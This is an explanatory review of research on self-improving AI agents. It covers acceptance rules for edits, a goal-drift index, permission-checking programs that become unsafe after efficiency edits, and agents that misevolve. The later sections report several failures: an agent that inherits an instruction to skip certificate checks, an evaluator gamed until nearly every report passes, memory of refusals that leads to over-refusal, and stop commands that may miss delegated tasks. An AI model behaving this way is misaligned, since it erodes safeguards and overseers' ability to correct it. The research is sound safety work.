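A stricter acceptance rule can make a rising score more trustworthy. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule for agents that change everything except the language model. It weighs gains on tasks the agent used to fail against possible losses on those it used to pass. Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks, and an edit may shift its average score on the others by up to 0.05. The possible loss is

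0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03

The edit must therefore raise the overall average by more than 0.03, plus a margin for measurement error, through better results on the failed tasks. With enough suitable test data, this makes a harmful edit unlikely to pass, but it also limits improvement. When the agent fails only 5 per cent of tasks, the possible loss is 0.0475 and the largest possible gain is about 0.05, so with even a small measurement error, no edit can pass.

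The rule resembles the two-gate test of Wang, Dorchen and Jin, but protects performance on earlier tasks instead of limiting the agent's capacity. Its guarantee applies to a fixed task reward. An edit that changed the agent's goal would pass if the agent still scored well on the test tasks.

### What a drift index measures

Several experiments have looked for unwanted change over repeated cycles. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, improve its answers to 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles. The tasks were split equally among programming, mathematics and questions that tempt people into false beliefs. After each cycle, the researchers' program turned an assessment of the answer into a new prompt.

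They measured change with a "Goal Drift Index":

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution

The first three terms measure how far the latest answer has moved from the first. The fourth compares the overall pattern of recent answers with the original pattern. If the four distances are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the index is about 0.33. The researchers chose the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using a small set of answers that people had labelled for drift.

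| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 98.7% |

The constraints included writing valid code and not inventing facts. All 170 violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half involved fabrication. Truthfulness also improved least, which suggests that it may be harder to preserve than rules a program can easily check.

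Despite its name, the index measures behaviour rather than goals. A model drifts when it corrects a wrong answer, so some drift is a sign of success. A model could also acquire a different goal and still produce similar text. The constraint scores are more useful for safety, but they don't reveal final goals either.

The low drift scores are also weak evidence that the safeguards worked. The program was meant to stop a task when the index passed the threshold, which would help keep the average down, and Sahoo and colleagues did no comparison run without safeguards. They also give two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable result, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent. Their experiment is closer to repeated revision of an answer than to an agent rewriting itself.

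### Safe behaviour across versions

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of whether safeguards last. The researchers started with programs that correctly checked whether each action was permitted, then had language models edit the programs over many generations, mostly to make them cheaper to run. A program counted as fully correct only if it completed the permitted work and avoided forbidden actions, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

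One efficient program stored the fact that an action was permitted and checked again only when the user's access token, a digital pass, changed. It passed every initial test. The researchers then introduced a new kind of permission that depended on someone else's approval. If that person withdrew approval, the token stayed the same, so the efficient program continued to act without permission. The original program, which checked every time, remained safe.

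Three language models edited programs in 72 runs. After the rules changed, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. Later results depended on which programs the system tested under the new rules.

| Programs tested under the new rules | Unsafe programs in use at the end, out of 72 | Fully correct programs, out of 72 |
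|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 32 |
| Only the program chosen for further editing | 22 | 32 |
| Only the program chosen for use | 0 | 72 |
| Both | 0 | 72 |

The researchers then ran 48 histories using archive and selection software from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, the system kept using the same unsafe program until the end because it had scored well under the old rules, even though the archive already contained a correct program. Once the system updated its scores, it chose correct programs in all 48 histories, although new combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in three.

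Detecting a fault doesn't always remove it, because some systems keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. Returning to the original safe program fixed this in every case the researchers tested. Using the original program as the starting point for edits also helped. From the same 42 faulty programs, six further generations of editing left 14 unsafe when the editor worked on the faulty code, but only one when it worked on the original. Programs that passed full testing still cost on average over 43 per cent less to run, not counting the cost of the tests.

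The experiment measures constraints on action. The editing models had fixed weights, and the task of serving permitted requests never changed, so the results provide no evidence about final goals. They show how a system can lose a safeguard even when someone has written down the correct rule and a correct program is available. The tasks were small and the tests reliable, but a more general agent may face larger tasks or less reliable tests.

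### Unintended changes that later versions inherit

Language-model agents can also change in ways that nobody requested. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied four routes: changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. Pu and colleagues report that safety behaviour deteriorated through each route in some of the systems tested. These changes in behaviour and in obedience to constraints don't establish that an agent wants something new.

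Changes to an agent's memory alone can affect how safely it acts. Pu and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent that became more likely to take unsafe actions after storing records of harmless tasks it had completed. Storing records of refusals made unsafe actions less likely, but also led the agent to refuse legitimate requests. Its weights stayed the same, so the difference came from the examples it consulted.

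Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that Hyperagents could pass a fault on to its later versions. They tested it with a contaminated benchmark, in which some tasks involved websites whose security certificates hadn't come from a recognised authority. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which normally help confirm that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

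Skipping the checks began as a way to get through particular tests and continued after that reason no longer applied. This resembles Pei Wang's description of a mind whose derived goals gradually stop depending on the original ones. But an instruction in a prompt is very different from a final goal, and a developer who found the instruction could delete it.

A system that can edit its own scoring comes closer to changing its goal, because the score determines which versions survive. In another study that Pu and colleagues discuss, an evaluator developed alongside the skills it judged. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points, almost every report passed one measure of quality, so that measure could no longer distinguish good reports from bad ones. The system hadn't simply become worse at its work, because a separate measure of skill improved.

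### What nobody has tested yet

Pu and colleagues identify a gap between the theorems about idealised agents and these experiments. The experiments involve real language models, but they usually cover few changes and focus more on ability than safety. Of the systems whose test lengths the survey compares, one edited itself 15 times and another went through 100 rounds of search, far short of Yudkowsky's billion changes.

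It is also unclear how often these systems become better at improving themselves. An audit cited by the survey found 26 studies claiming to improve the improvement process, but only four compared the old and new processes from the same starting point with equal resources. Without that comparison, a better result might come from extra computing time or from improvements the new process inherited. The same comparison would be needed to tell whether a revised process was more likely to weaken safeguards.

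Even fewer experiments test correction. Researchers have repaired unsafe agents, but there is little evidence about whether the repairs last once self-improvement resumes. In one study, a monitor examined records of an agent's reasoning after the agent had finished changing, so the study did not show how the agent would have developed with the monitor active. Pu and colleagues also ask whether a stop command would still reach every delegated task after an agent had changed how it delegates. The agent might accept the command while tasks it had already passed to other programs continued.

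None of these experiments gives an agent a known final goal and tests which successor it chooses when the successors' final goals differ. The Darwin Gödel Machine also doesn't train a new language model for its successors. Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work, so people still decide what the model inside each version is trained to value.
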